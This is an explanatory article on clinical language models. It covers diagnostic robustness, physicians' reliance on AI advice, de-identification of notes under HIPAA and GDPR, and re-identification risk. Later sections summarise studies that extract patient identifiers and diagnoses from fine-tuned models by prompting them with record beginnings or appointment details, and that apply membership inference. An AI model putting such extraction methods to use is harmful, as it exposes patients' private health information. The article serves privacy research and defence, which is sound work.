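More important for a hospital that wants to use such a system, every patient in the Bao and Schwethelm tests had one of the listed diseases, and Schwethelm and colleagues kept only cases with enough recorded evidence to diagnose. The tests therefore don't measure how often a model would diagnose one of these diseases in a patient who has none of them. Without that rate, the hospital can't calculate the positive predictive value in an ordinary emergency department.

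Most of the evidence also comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, which treated both Brodeur and colleagues' patients and those in the public database behind the other studies. Bao and colleagues also tested predictions of death, but not diagnosis, on patients at Stanford, with similar results. LLMs may handle unfamiliar headings better than the influenza parser that failed when it was moved from Utah to Pittsburgh, but a hospital should check this on its own notes.

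### Same patient, different words

A doctor would expect the same diagnosis whether a note says "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", but older LLMs often changed their diagnosis with the wording. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Hager's 2024 study, performance varied by 8% to 50% with the phrasing and by 5% to 18% with the order of the information.

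More recent systems seem steadier. Bao and colleagues tried 14 variations of their test, reordering the options, rewording the questions or changing the format of the record. Accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. However, average accuracy would also stay the same if as many diagnoses went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The Finnish study measured how often rewording a question changed the meaning of a model's answer. Llama-3.1-70B's answers to two wordings of a question had the same meaning 97.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Even with the best model, about 1% of responses belonged to pairs in which one wording produced the right answer and the other a clinically significant error.

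Alkaeed and colleagues generated ten reworded versions of each of 200 exam-type questions and tested 16 open models on them. Checking that the new versions kept the original meaning was difficult, because "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can score as nearly identical on standard similarity measures. The researchers therefore kept a version only if software found that it and the original each implied the other. An LLM then checked the versions that passed, and a clinical expert audited them.

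Models with extra medical training were not consistently more stable than general ones. A model's confidence also poorly predicted whether its answer would change, so a doctor couldn't take high confidence as a sign that the wording didn't matter. The test used exam questions, which are tidier than clinical notes, so it needs repeating on real notes with the models hospitals now use.

### When none of the options is right

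A patient may have a disease that isn't on the system's list of possible diagnoses. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from medical exams and published cases to test how 17 LLMs handle this, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2 1B to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

Adding wrong options made the models less accurate. On one set of exam questions, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell 7 percentage points when the number of wrong options rose from one to two, and another 4 when it rose to three. The models did much worse when the researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". On the published cases, with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. Random guessing would have chosen it 25% of the time.

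The wording of that last option also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". Asking the model to reason step by step did not reliably help it choose the correct diagnosis when that was available, and it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the published cases by 13 points.

Doctors don't usually give a model four options, so these percentages don't apply directly to diagnosis from notes. But many diagnostic systems choose from a fixed list, and a system that avoids "none of these" would diagnose healthy patients with a disease. Developers' tests should include patients with unlisted diseases and patients with no disease.

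### Finding the one wrong sentence

Hospitals might also want an LLM to check a diagnosis that a doctor has already written. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested this with pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, and only one version of that sentence contained an error, such as the wrong bacterium. The model saw each note separately and had to decide whether the note contained an error.

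The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the note that was wrong and cleared the one that was right. Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse than that. The models had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and included versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and MedGemma.

A model with this failure can still get a moderate score on ordinary measures. If half the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note finds all the errors, and half its flags are correct. Its F-measure is 0.67, although it never judges both notes in a pair correctly. The models that flagged both notes usually identified the sentence with the error, but they also flagged the corrected version. Larger models may do better, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a small local model to check diagnoses unless the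 model has passed a test like this.

### Telling a model which mistakes are worse

A missed case of sepsis is worse than an unnecessary check, so a hospital may want a system to flag patients even at low risk. If the costs of the two errors are known, the best cut-off is:

> cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every patient whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case, the cut-off rises to 20/21, or about 95%. With naive Bayes, a developer can adjust for either situation just by moving the cut-off, provided the scores are accurate probabilities.

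In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve the same effect by describing the costs in the prompt. They used four older models, Qwen-2.5 (7B and 32B) and Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B). The researchers turned 768 diabetes records, each containing eight measurements, into text. These cases were much simpler than clinical notes. The prompts covered 11 cost ratios, phrased in three ways.

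Scores taken from inside the models separated high-risk from low-risk patients as well as conventional classifiers did, with an AUC of about 0.83. But the models' answers often didn't adjust correctly to how serious each kind of error was. They shifted in the right direction for both kinds of error, and in the right order as the errors became more serious, in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. It seems safer to extract a score from the model and set the cut-off outside it.

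### What physicians do with the advice

A model's good diagnosis helps the patient only if the doctor uses it well. Brodeur and colleagues give results from an earlier randomised trial in which 50 generalist physicians worked on written cases. The typical score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with their usual resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who could use it may have scored lower than the model because they ignored its advice or asked it the wrong questions.

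A 2026 clinical trial of certified diagnostic software, which may not have been an LLM, also found no gain in doctors' accuracy. The software did save them time, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that help from a language model clearly improved physicians' accuracy but also led to a new kind of error. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered exam-type questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system based on Llama-4 Scout and the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the system's answer and could then change their own.

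Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows their reactions by whether they thought at least one source supported the system's answer.

| Situation | What the physician should do | Source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Adopt the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
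| Physician right, system wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians found the citations convincing, they made better use of good advice but were much worse at resisting bad advice. The figures for bad advice come from only 48 decisions, and the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. The study also had no control group, so physicians may have made some of the corrections just because they looked at the question again.

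Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who received incorrect LLM output often missed the errors and made less accurate diagnoses. Doctors can also influence the model, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis in the prompt, the model's agreement may not be an independent second opinion.

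One way to limit harm is to send uncertain cases to a doctor without suggesting that the system has solved them. Bao and colleagues set a confidence cut-off so that Decision2Care would keep about half of its cases. Of the 269 it kept, 265 were correct, and 67 of its 71 errors were among the cases it passed on. In each of the four confident errors, a single imaging report had pushed its confidence above the cut-off. A doctor who read the same report might well make the same mistake. To find out whether this arrangement helps patients, researchers would need to randomise doctors or hospitals to use it in practice and compare the final diagnoses.

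### Where a small classifier is still the better choice

Small classifiers suit narrow questions that come up many times a day and for which a hospital has plenty of labelled examples, such as which syndrome a chief complaint belongs to.

Cost matters less than it used to. At the prices in Bao and colleagues' study, running the LLM agent on all 238,722 emergency visits in the Pittsburgh influenza study would cost about $9,000 with GPT-OSS-120B or $35,000 with Claude Sonnet 5. A hospital could afford that for full diagnostic work-ups, but it would be wasteful for a daily count of patients with coughs. The agent also takes a minute and a half per patient, which is slow for an alert that should appear as the triage nurse finishes typing.

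Hospitals that won't send notes to an outside company also have to consider hardware. Naive Bayes runs on any office computer, but in the Finnish study Llama-3.1-70B needed up to 148 gigabytes of graphics memory. Storing the model's numbers less precisely reduced this to 54 gigabytes and lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. Qwen3-30B, stored the same way, needed 21 gigabytes and scored 94.1%.

Stronger reasons to choose a small classifier are that developers can inspect it and calibrate it to local patients. With naive Bayes, they can read the weights, adjust the prior to match how common a disease is at the clinic, and check the probabilities against local patients after every retraining. An LLM has billions of weights, and no single one represents the share of a clinic's patients who have influenza, so developers can't adjust that prior directly.

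An LLM is probably a better choice than a small classifier for unusual illnesses, long records and diseases with few labelled cases. The two can also work together, with the LLM replacing the parser that extracts findings for the classifier. Schwethelm and colleagues used LLMs and simple rules to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables for €1,895, less than one cent each. Doctors who checked samples of the LLMs' work judged 95% of the physical examination entries correct. A small classifier could calculate the probability of influenza from such a table, using counts from the hospital's own patients. Developers would still need to test the two parts together, because the classifier would treat any finding the LLM invented as real.

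## Can a patient's narrative be made anonymous?

The invented note about the feverish teacher contains no name, address, date or record number, but it mentions that the patient teaches at the village school and is married to the fire chief. Anyone from the village would know who this is and would also learn about the mother's tuberculosis.

De-identification means removing or replacing the details in a record that point to a person. A hospital can delete the column of names from a table, but identifiers can appear anywhere in a note and can be hard to recognise. In examples from HHS, the US health department, "5/97" might be a date or a ratio, and "Newark, NJ" might be where the patient lives or where the patient crashed a car.

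A patient's story can identify them even without such details. In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift and one who left prison on a particular date.

Researchers can estimate the risk of re-identification from a table by counting how many people share the same combination of facts. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out over half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out about 0.04%. Ford and colleagues point out that nobody can do this calculation for a collection of notes, because the facts differ from note to note and are unknown until someone reads them or software extracts them. They describe a project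 that searched a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals for revealing details. Some details, such as a divorce, would not identify a patient on their own, but several records on the same patient increased the risk.

### Two American routes and a European test

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. The more mechanical one, Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, dates more exact than the year, ages over 89, most places smaller than a state, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone.

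HHS says a hospital must remove a remark identifying the patient as executive vice president of the state university. A hospital that noticed the mention of the fire chief in the teacher's notes would probably have to remove that too. But this duty depends on "actual knowledge", which means clear and direct knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient. Knowing about re-identification studies doesn't count. A hospital that uses software to process a million notes may never notice such a detail.

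The other route is for a qualified expert to determine, and document, that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HHS sets no number for this. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). Some experts put a time limit on their approval because technology and the available public information change. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) points out that Safe Harbor carries less legal risk, since the law itself defines what to remove.

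HHS acknowledges that either method leaves some risk of identification, but HIPAA no longer restricts the use of a record once it meets the de-identification standard.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a test for anonymity rather than listing identifiers to remove. Information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that someone could treat them differently, even without knowing their names. The chance of this must be insignificant in practice,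 but need not be zero.

The draft lists friends, neighbours, colleagues and rogue employees among the people who might identify someone. The EDPB warns hospitals and other data holders against relying on a lack of motive, since people also identify others by accident. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protections but can't replace them.

The same text can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this for data in which codes replace names, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If a hospital sends patient extracts to an independent research institute, the EDPB would judge whether they are anonymous from the institute's point of view. The teacher's note might therefore be anonymous for an institute in another country, but not for the hospital that keeps the original. If the institute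 published the note, the villagers could also read it and might recognise the patient.

A dataset counts as anonymous only if no one in it can be identified. If a village teacher could be recognised from one note in a set of a million, the GDPR could apply to the whole set, unless the hospital handled that note separately.

### How the software finds identifiers

Suppose a note says "Temp rose overnight. Seen by Dr Rose on 3 May, husband on 555-0142." De-identification software can use several methods to find the identifiers:

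- **Patterns** describe the form of an identifier, such as a phone number or a date. They would catch "3 May" and "555-0142".
- **Dictionaries** list names and places. They would catch "Dr Rose", but might also delete the verb in "Temp rose".
- **Trained taggers** are neural networks that have learned from labelled notes to use the surrounding words, so "Dr" helps to show which "rose" is a name.
- **LLMs** receive instructions, and perhaps some examples, and list the identifiers they find. Other software then removes these from the note.

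Software can also look up the patient's name in the hospital's records and search the note for it. Ford and colleagues report that an Australian system using this approach removed every patient name in its test.

Researchers usually report recall (also called sensitivity), the share of identifiers found, and precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes an early program that combined patterns, dictionaries and simple rules, and had a recall of 97% and a precision of 75%. People working by hand are not necessarily better. Neamatullah's team had 14 clinicians search 130 notes, and the clinicians' recall ranged from 63% to 94%, according to *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019). Ford and colleagues report that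 the successful systems in a 2014 public competition reached 97% to 99% on both measures.

Name-finding software can do much worse on notes from another hospital. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites a tagger trained on competition notes that found only 39% of the names in a separate collection of nursing notes. Dictionary tools found 97%, but they may have had an advantage because one of them, Neamatullah's program, was developed on that collection.

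LLMs seem to work better than conventional tools on unfamiliar notes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) compared tools on notes about children with cancer at a Texas hospital. Two conventional tools had a recall of 76% and 80%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 96% and a precision of 88%. The study also found identifiers that the human labellers had missed, so published recall figures can be too high.

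Burkin developed a toolkit that combines several methods and runs inside the hospital, so no text has to leave the hospital. The table compares two versions of the toolkit with an existing tagger from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. Invented identifiers replaced the real ones in the test notes.

| Method | Recall, nursing notes | Precision, nursing notes | Recall, discharge summaries |
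|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, trained tagger and LLM | 98.9% | 54% | 95.3% |
| Patterns and LLM | 96.5% | 83% | 94% |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 96.1% | 64% | 74% |

The LLM and a trained tagger together found more identifiers, mainly places, than the LLM alone, but nearly half of their removals from the nursing notes were mistakes. Asking the LLM to check its own findings was a bad fix because it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

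The large gap on discharge summaries needs some caution because it came almost entirely from blanks in the original data that Burkin's rules couldn't classify and Burkin had filled with made-up names. Each method found more than 99% of all other identifiers in the summaries.

### What 99% means for a whole note

Recall is measured per identifier, and a note may contain many, so software with 99% recall can leave identifiers in more than 1% of notes. If a note has ten identifiers and the software misses each one independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that it finds all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. About 10% of such notes would keep at least one identifier, which is nearly 100,000 in a collection of a million such notes.

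The table gives the share of notes that would keep at least one identifier. Burkin's discharge summaries had 59 each on average.

| Recall | 1 identifier per note | 10 per note | 59 per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

The length of the notes therefore matters as much as the software. Burkin's 1,307 nursing notes contained only 889 identifiers. The best version missed ten of them, so it left an identifier in fewer than 1% of the notes.

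Misses are not fully independent, because software that fails to find an unusual surname once will probably miss it again later in the note. For a given recall, fewer notes will therefore still contain an identifier than the table suggests, but those that do may repeat it several times.

An identifier left in a note doesn't always reveal the patient. As Ford and colleagues point out, the first name "James" would probably identify nobody in the UK. But software that found every name, date and number would leave the teacher's note unchanged, because it contains none.

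### Hiding the leftovers

If software replaces every name it finds with "[NAME]", any name it misses stands out as real. In 2013, Carrell and colleagues described an alternative called hiding in plain sight, which replaces identifiers with realistic substitutes. For example, "Anna Berg" becomes "Mary Cole", and a reader who sees a name can't tell whether it is a substitute or one the software missed.

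Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which readers, even clinicians looking at their own notes, found it nearly impossible to pick out the real identifiers. *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) also reported minimal risk with Scottish data.

The substitutes have to be convincing to hide any real names the software misses. Stanford's software matches a substitute name to the patient's gender but not to their ethnicity, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. A real name the software missed might stand out because it fits the rest of the story better than the substitutes do. Replacing a name consistently can also expose a mention that was missed. If the software changes four mentions of "Anna" to "Mary" and misses the fifth, a careful reader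 may notice. Most de-identification software doesn't offer realistic substitutes, according to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, a 2025 paper.

Substitute names would not protect the teacher, whose note has no names to replace. Someone would have to make the story vaguer, for example by changing "teaches at the village school" to "works with children" and deleting the husband's job. This keeps the fact that matters for diagnosis, that the patient spends the day among children who may have influenza. But the person or program making the change has to recognize both which details identify the patient and which matter medically.

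### What a classifier loses

Removing too much from a note can make it less useful for diagnosis. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, a 2025 survey, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues warn that removing the wrong text can change clinically relevant facts. They also find that papers on de-identification with LLMs often report near-perfect results that may be hard to reproduce.

Suppose software wrongly deletes the word "fever" from 5% of all notes, chosen at random. The word becomes rarer by the same proportion in influenza notes and other notes, so its likelihood ratio remains 4 and a naive Bayes classifier learns almost the same weight. The deletions mainly harm the patients whose notes lost the word. If the teacher were one of them, the classifier would count only "cough" and calculate a 25% probability of influenza instead of 57%.

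A larger problem can arise if a hospital trains a classifier on de-identified notes and then uses it on the original notes, which contain many names absent from its training data. With add-one smoothing, each unfamiliar surname could count as evidence for the rarer diagnosis. Developers can prevent this by ignoring unknown words or by de-identifying new notes in the same way before classifying them.

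Removing names may sometimes help a model diagnose correctly. If one doctor runs the influenza clinic, that doctor's name can become a false clue, much like a template phrase. Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove clinicians' names, but developers may want to remove them anyway.

There is little direct evidence of how much accuracy classifiers lose when identifiers are blanked out of notes. The closest is *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models Through a Critical Assessment* (2024), which used notes generated by LLMs. In most of its comparisons, programs assigned diagnosis codes more accurately when the notes contained realistic dummy identifiers instead of blanks. Dummy identifiers may therefore be better than blanks for accuracy as well as privacy, but this needs testing on real notes.

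### Can a language model work out who the patient is?

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether patients' notes can be made anonymous, using 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used tool, and trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the month and year of the note. They then estimated how often these predictions would identify the right person in a complete list of the patients.

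The model predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy. Its AUC for predicting the borough was 0.78 with the identifiers removed from the notes, compared with 0.83 with them left in. The AUC was 0.59 when the model had only the diagnosis, which is slightly better than chance. Philter may have missed some place names, which would have helped the model with the full notes, but this can't explain the result from diagnoses alone.

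The highest estimated chance of picking the right patient was 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. Guessing the most common answer for each fact gave a chance of at most 0.0091%, or about 1 in 11,000. Jiang and colleagues argue that even 0.34% is serious across a large population and would mean identifying about 170 patients in a public hospital database the size of MIMIC-IV.

The experiment made identification easier by using a complete list of a hospital's patients and thousands of its notes with the answers attached, which an outsider would rarely have. But it also made identification harder, because the model was tiny by current standards, predicted only six broad facts, and didn't use details like the fire chief, which would narrow the search far more than a borough. Stronger models can use such details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that LLM agents could link some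 anonymous online accounts to real people, though it didn't test clinical notes.

An average is also a poor measure of the risk to the most identifiable patients. Most people with a cough in New York may have almost no chance of being identified, but a neighbour who reads the village teacher's note will almost certainly recognise the teacher. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes checking each document before release. Software simulates an attempt to identify the patient and produces a list of candidates that contains the right person with a chosen level of confidence. If the list is too short, the hospital edits the document further or withholds it. The result depends on how well the simulation matches what a real person might know, and a list of public facts may not include who is married to whom in a village.

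### Few known cases, and controls on access

Ford and colleagues found little sign that any of this has happened to real patients. They cite a review that found only six published attempts to re-identify health data, none of which involved clinical text. Most were by researchers showing that re-identification was possible, usually with data that had not been de-identified to an existing standard. In the one attempt on data that met such a standard, the success rate was 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient harmed through MIMIC-III, a hospital database that has been almost publicly available for years.

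This evidence is more reassuring about large-scale attacks than about a neighbour or colleague who recognises one patient. That person has no reason to publish the discovery, and the patient may never learn of it. Most of the published attempts at re-identification also predate LLMs that can read thousands of notes cheaply.

Hospitals can reduce the risk further by controlling who sees the notes. In the UK, researchers usually work in a secure data environment, which Ford and colleagues compare to a reference library because approved people can use the data there but can't take it away. Staff check the researchers, their projects and any results they want to export, and the system stops them from bringing in other datasets to match against the notes. One such environment, at a mental health trust in south London, has operated for more than 15 years, overseen by a patient-led committee. Its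 text-processing programs have supported more than 300 published studies.

Ford and colleagues express the remaining risk as a product:

> chance of re-identification = chance that an identifier remains × chance that a reader recognises it as real × chance that someone with bad intentions gets access

They estimate the first term at roughly 1% to 3% and the other two near zero, and conclude that the overall risk is very low. Several of them work with such databases, including one at a company that runs them. They therefore know the safeguards well but also have an interest in the databases being used.

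The formula covers only leftover identifiers and has no term for the chance that someone recognises a patient from their story, although Ford and colleagues discuss this possibility elsewhere in the paper. For the teacher, the first two terms are irrelevant, and the risk depends on whether anyone with access knows the village. Access controls make this unlikely by limiting the number of readers, and a hospital can lower the chance further by not giving local researchers notes about their own neighbours. HHS raises a similar case, in which a researcher could recognise a relative from a series of operations.

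It therefore seems safer to replace the obvious identifiers in detailed notes with realistic substitutes and still treat the result as confidential. A hospital also has to decide whether a model trained on the notes can leave the secure environment, since the model may have retained some of their text.

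## Can a trained model reveal what was in the notes?

A hospital that shares a trained model is sharing numbers calculated from the notes, not the notes themselves. Nobody could rebuild most of the notes from those numbers, but it is sometimes possible to recover parts of them. How much a person can recover depends on the type of model, how the hospital trained it and what that person already knows about the patient.

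### A surname in the word table

Naive Bayes is the easiest case to check because the model is a table of word counts. Suppose a hospital trains a tuberculosis classifier on one note from each of 1,000 patients, three of whom have the disease. Part of the table might look like this.

| Word | Tuberculosis notes (3) | Other notes (997) |
|---|---|---|
| cough | 3 | 240 |
| village | 1 | 12 |
| Lindqvist | 1 | 0 |

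Anyone who knows that a person called Lindqvist goes to this hospital might conclude that Lindqvist has tuberculosis, though Lindqvist may be the doctor. Publishing smoothed probabilities instead of counts doesn't help, because a reader can work back to the counts. In the Bernoulli version, a word in one of the three tuberculosis notes gets a probability of (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 40%, and a word in none of them gets 20%. If only one patient had tuberculosis, that column would list every word in the patient's note, with only the order missing.

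The simplest remedy is to drop every word that appears in fewer than, say, five patients' records, however many notes repeat it. Dropping "Lindqvist" barely reduces accuracy, but the rule also removes the names of rare diseases. It keeps "village", which appears in 13 patients' notes but only one tuberculosis note, so the hospital should also leave out diagnoses with very few patients. Even then, if the hospital published an updated table every week, a reader could subtract the old table from the new one and get the counts for that week's patients alone.

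Unlike a word table, which can't store a sentence, a neural network that generates text may reproduce one from its training notes. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* describes networks trained on de-identified notes, with the rarest words removed. It warns that a phrase such as "the accident was widely reported in the press" could still identify a patient, although every word in it is common.

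### Memorisation and membership

Memorisation occurs when a trained model retains particular training records in a form that someone can recover. Membership inference means judging whether a given person's record was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts that record. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on records from its HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was used would reveal their diagnosis.

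A model can guess correctly about a patient without having memorised their record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. If the model is given only high blood pressure and knee pain, and suggests tuberculosis because this patient's training record contained it, it has revealed private information. Researchers therefore compare patients whose records were in the training data with similar patients whose records were not.

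*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on notes from a Boston hospital. The notes were already de-identified, so the researchers inserted invented names, trained BERT networks on them and tried to recover each patient's conditions from the name. For diagnosis codes, the basic network reached an AUC of 0.61. Ranking conditions by frequency alone reached 0.93, so the names gave an attacker nothing useful. Adding the patient's name to every sentence barely changed the result. The researchers also couldn't use the network to identify which names it had been trained on (AUC 0.51).

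This was reassuring about BERT, which learns to fill gaps in text, but Lehman and colleagues cautioned that models built to generate text might memorise more, and that names were unusually rare in these notes. They advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

### What newer models gave away

Later tests on text-generating models recovered much more from the notes. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to improve its diagnoses. Its first suggestion was then correct for 54.8% of patients, up from 48.6%. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of each training record, its continuations contained 3,192 identifying details from the originals: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names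 belonged to clinicians.

The fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) of the original in 2% of cases when given the first 50 tokens, and in 28% when given the first 500. Without fine-tuning, the model did so in 7% of cases when given the first 500, so some of the matching text was probably predictable. Anyone who has 500 tokens of a patient's record also already knows a lot about the patient.

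*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested what someone with less information about a patient could learn from a model. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378,035 notes from 192 US family practices, with the identifiers left in. All 26,948 patients had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as depression or HIV. The researchers then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and checked whether the note it generated revealed a diagnosis. The table shows the AUCs for patients in the training data, and how much higher their average AUC was than the average for similar patients who were not in it.

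| What the tester knew | Average AUC, six diagnoses | Excess over patients not in training | AUC, abortion | AUC, HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age, sex and occupation | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Public facts, name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

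A stranger who knew only public facts learned almost nothing. The details in the last row appear in an ordinary appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might see. With those details, 96% of the generated notes contained text copied from the patient's record, on average from almost three different notes.

The AUCs overstate the leak's reliability because they cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, only about a third of the generated notes mentioned abortion or HIV. When the model attributed HIV to a patient based on appointment details, it was always right, but nearly half of the test patients had HIV. Among ordinary patients, where HIV is rarer, even a few false statements could outnumber the true ones.

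Much of the copied text was also harmless. Templates made up 36% of it, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. Clinicians' habit of copying text from one note to another probably made the harmful copying worse, since 37.5% of the revealing passages unique to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes. Deleting exact repeats may not solve this. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact duplicate.

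Removing identifiers before training would probably weaken the link between an appointment reminder and a record, but Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which patients are most exposed

Tests on other kinds of health model have found much weaker leaks. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tried to tell which of 20,000 question-and-answer pairs had been used to train a clinical model. They reached an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the pairs made no real difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text, but would learn little even with it.

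Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, measured memorisation by adding an A or a B at random to the end of 228,508 patients' coded records and training a model on them. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the letter, so the model can beat chance only by memorising it. The AUC was 0.55 for patients in the training data and 0.50, or chance, for others. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered almost every letter.

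A small hospital that trains a large model for too long could therefore seriously compromise its patients' privacy. Stopping earlier reduces the risk. In the Yale study, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data, and three more passes raised one measure of memorisation from 7.5% to 11.6%. But memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving.

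Averages can hide the patients most at risk, so Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend separate checks for people over 85, who made up about 5% of their database, and for patients with a diagnosis that occurs only once. Their model revealed no sensitive diagnoses when given only a patient's age. When given 50 codes from a patient's record, it sometimes predicted them, but often there were good medical reasons for the prediction.

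### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect what a hospital releases. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), about a phone keyboard, gives the standard definition. Applied to patients, it requires that for any two sets of records that differ by one patient, and for any possible set of results:

> P(result with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the patient) + δ

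The same must hold with the two sets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

In the tuberculosis table, the true count for "Lindqvist" is 1. The hospital could add random noise before publishing it, so that the table shows 0.3 or 2.1. Laplace noise, a standard choice, typically shifts a count by one or two when ε = 1, and δ can be zero. Any published value is then at most e (about 2.7) times as probable if Lindqvist is in the notes as if not. A reader who was 50% sure that Lindqvist is in the notes can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52%, but the noise is ten times as large.

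Noise of one or two hardly affects a count of 80 influenza notes that contain "fever". However, a note with 100 different words changes 100 counts. To keep ε at 1 for the whole patient, the hospital would need about 100 times as much noise on each count, which would make a count of 80 useless but leave a count of 80,000 accurate. This kind of privacy therefore reduces accuracy only slightly for common diseases in large datasets, but much more for rare ones. The hospital would also have to choose the vocabulary without looking at the notes, since listing "Lindqvist" at all would reveal that the name occurs.

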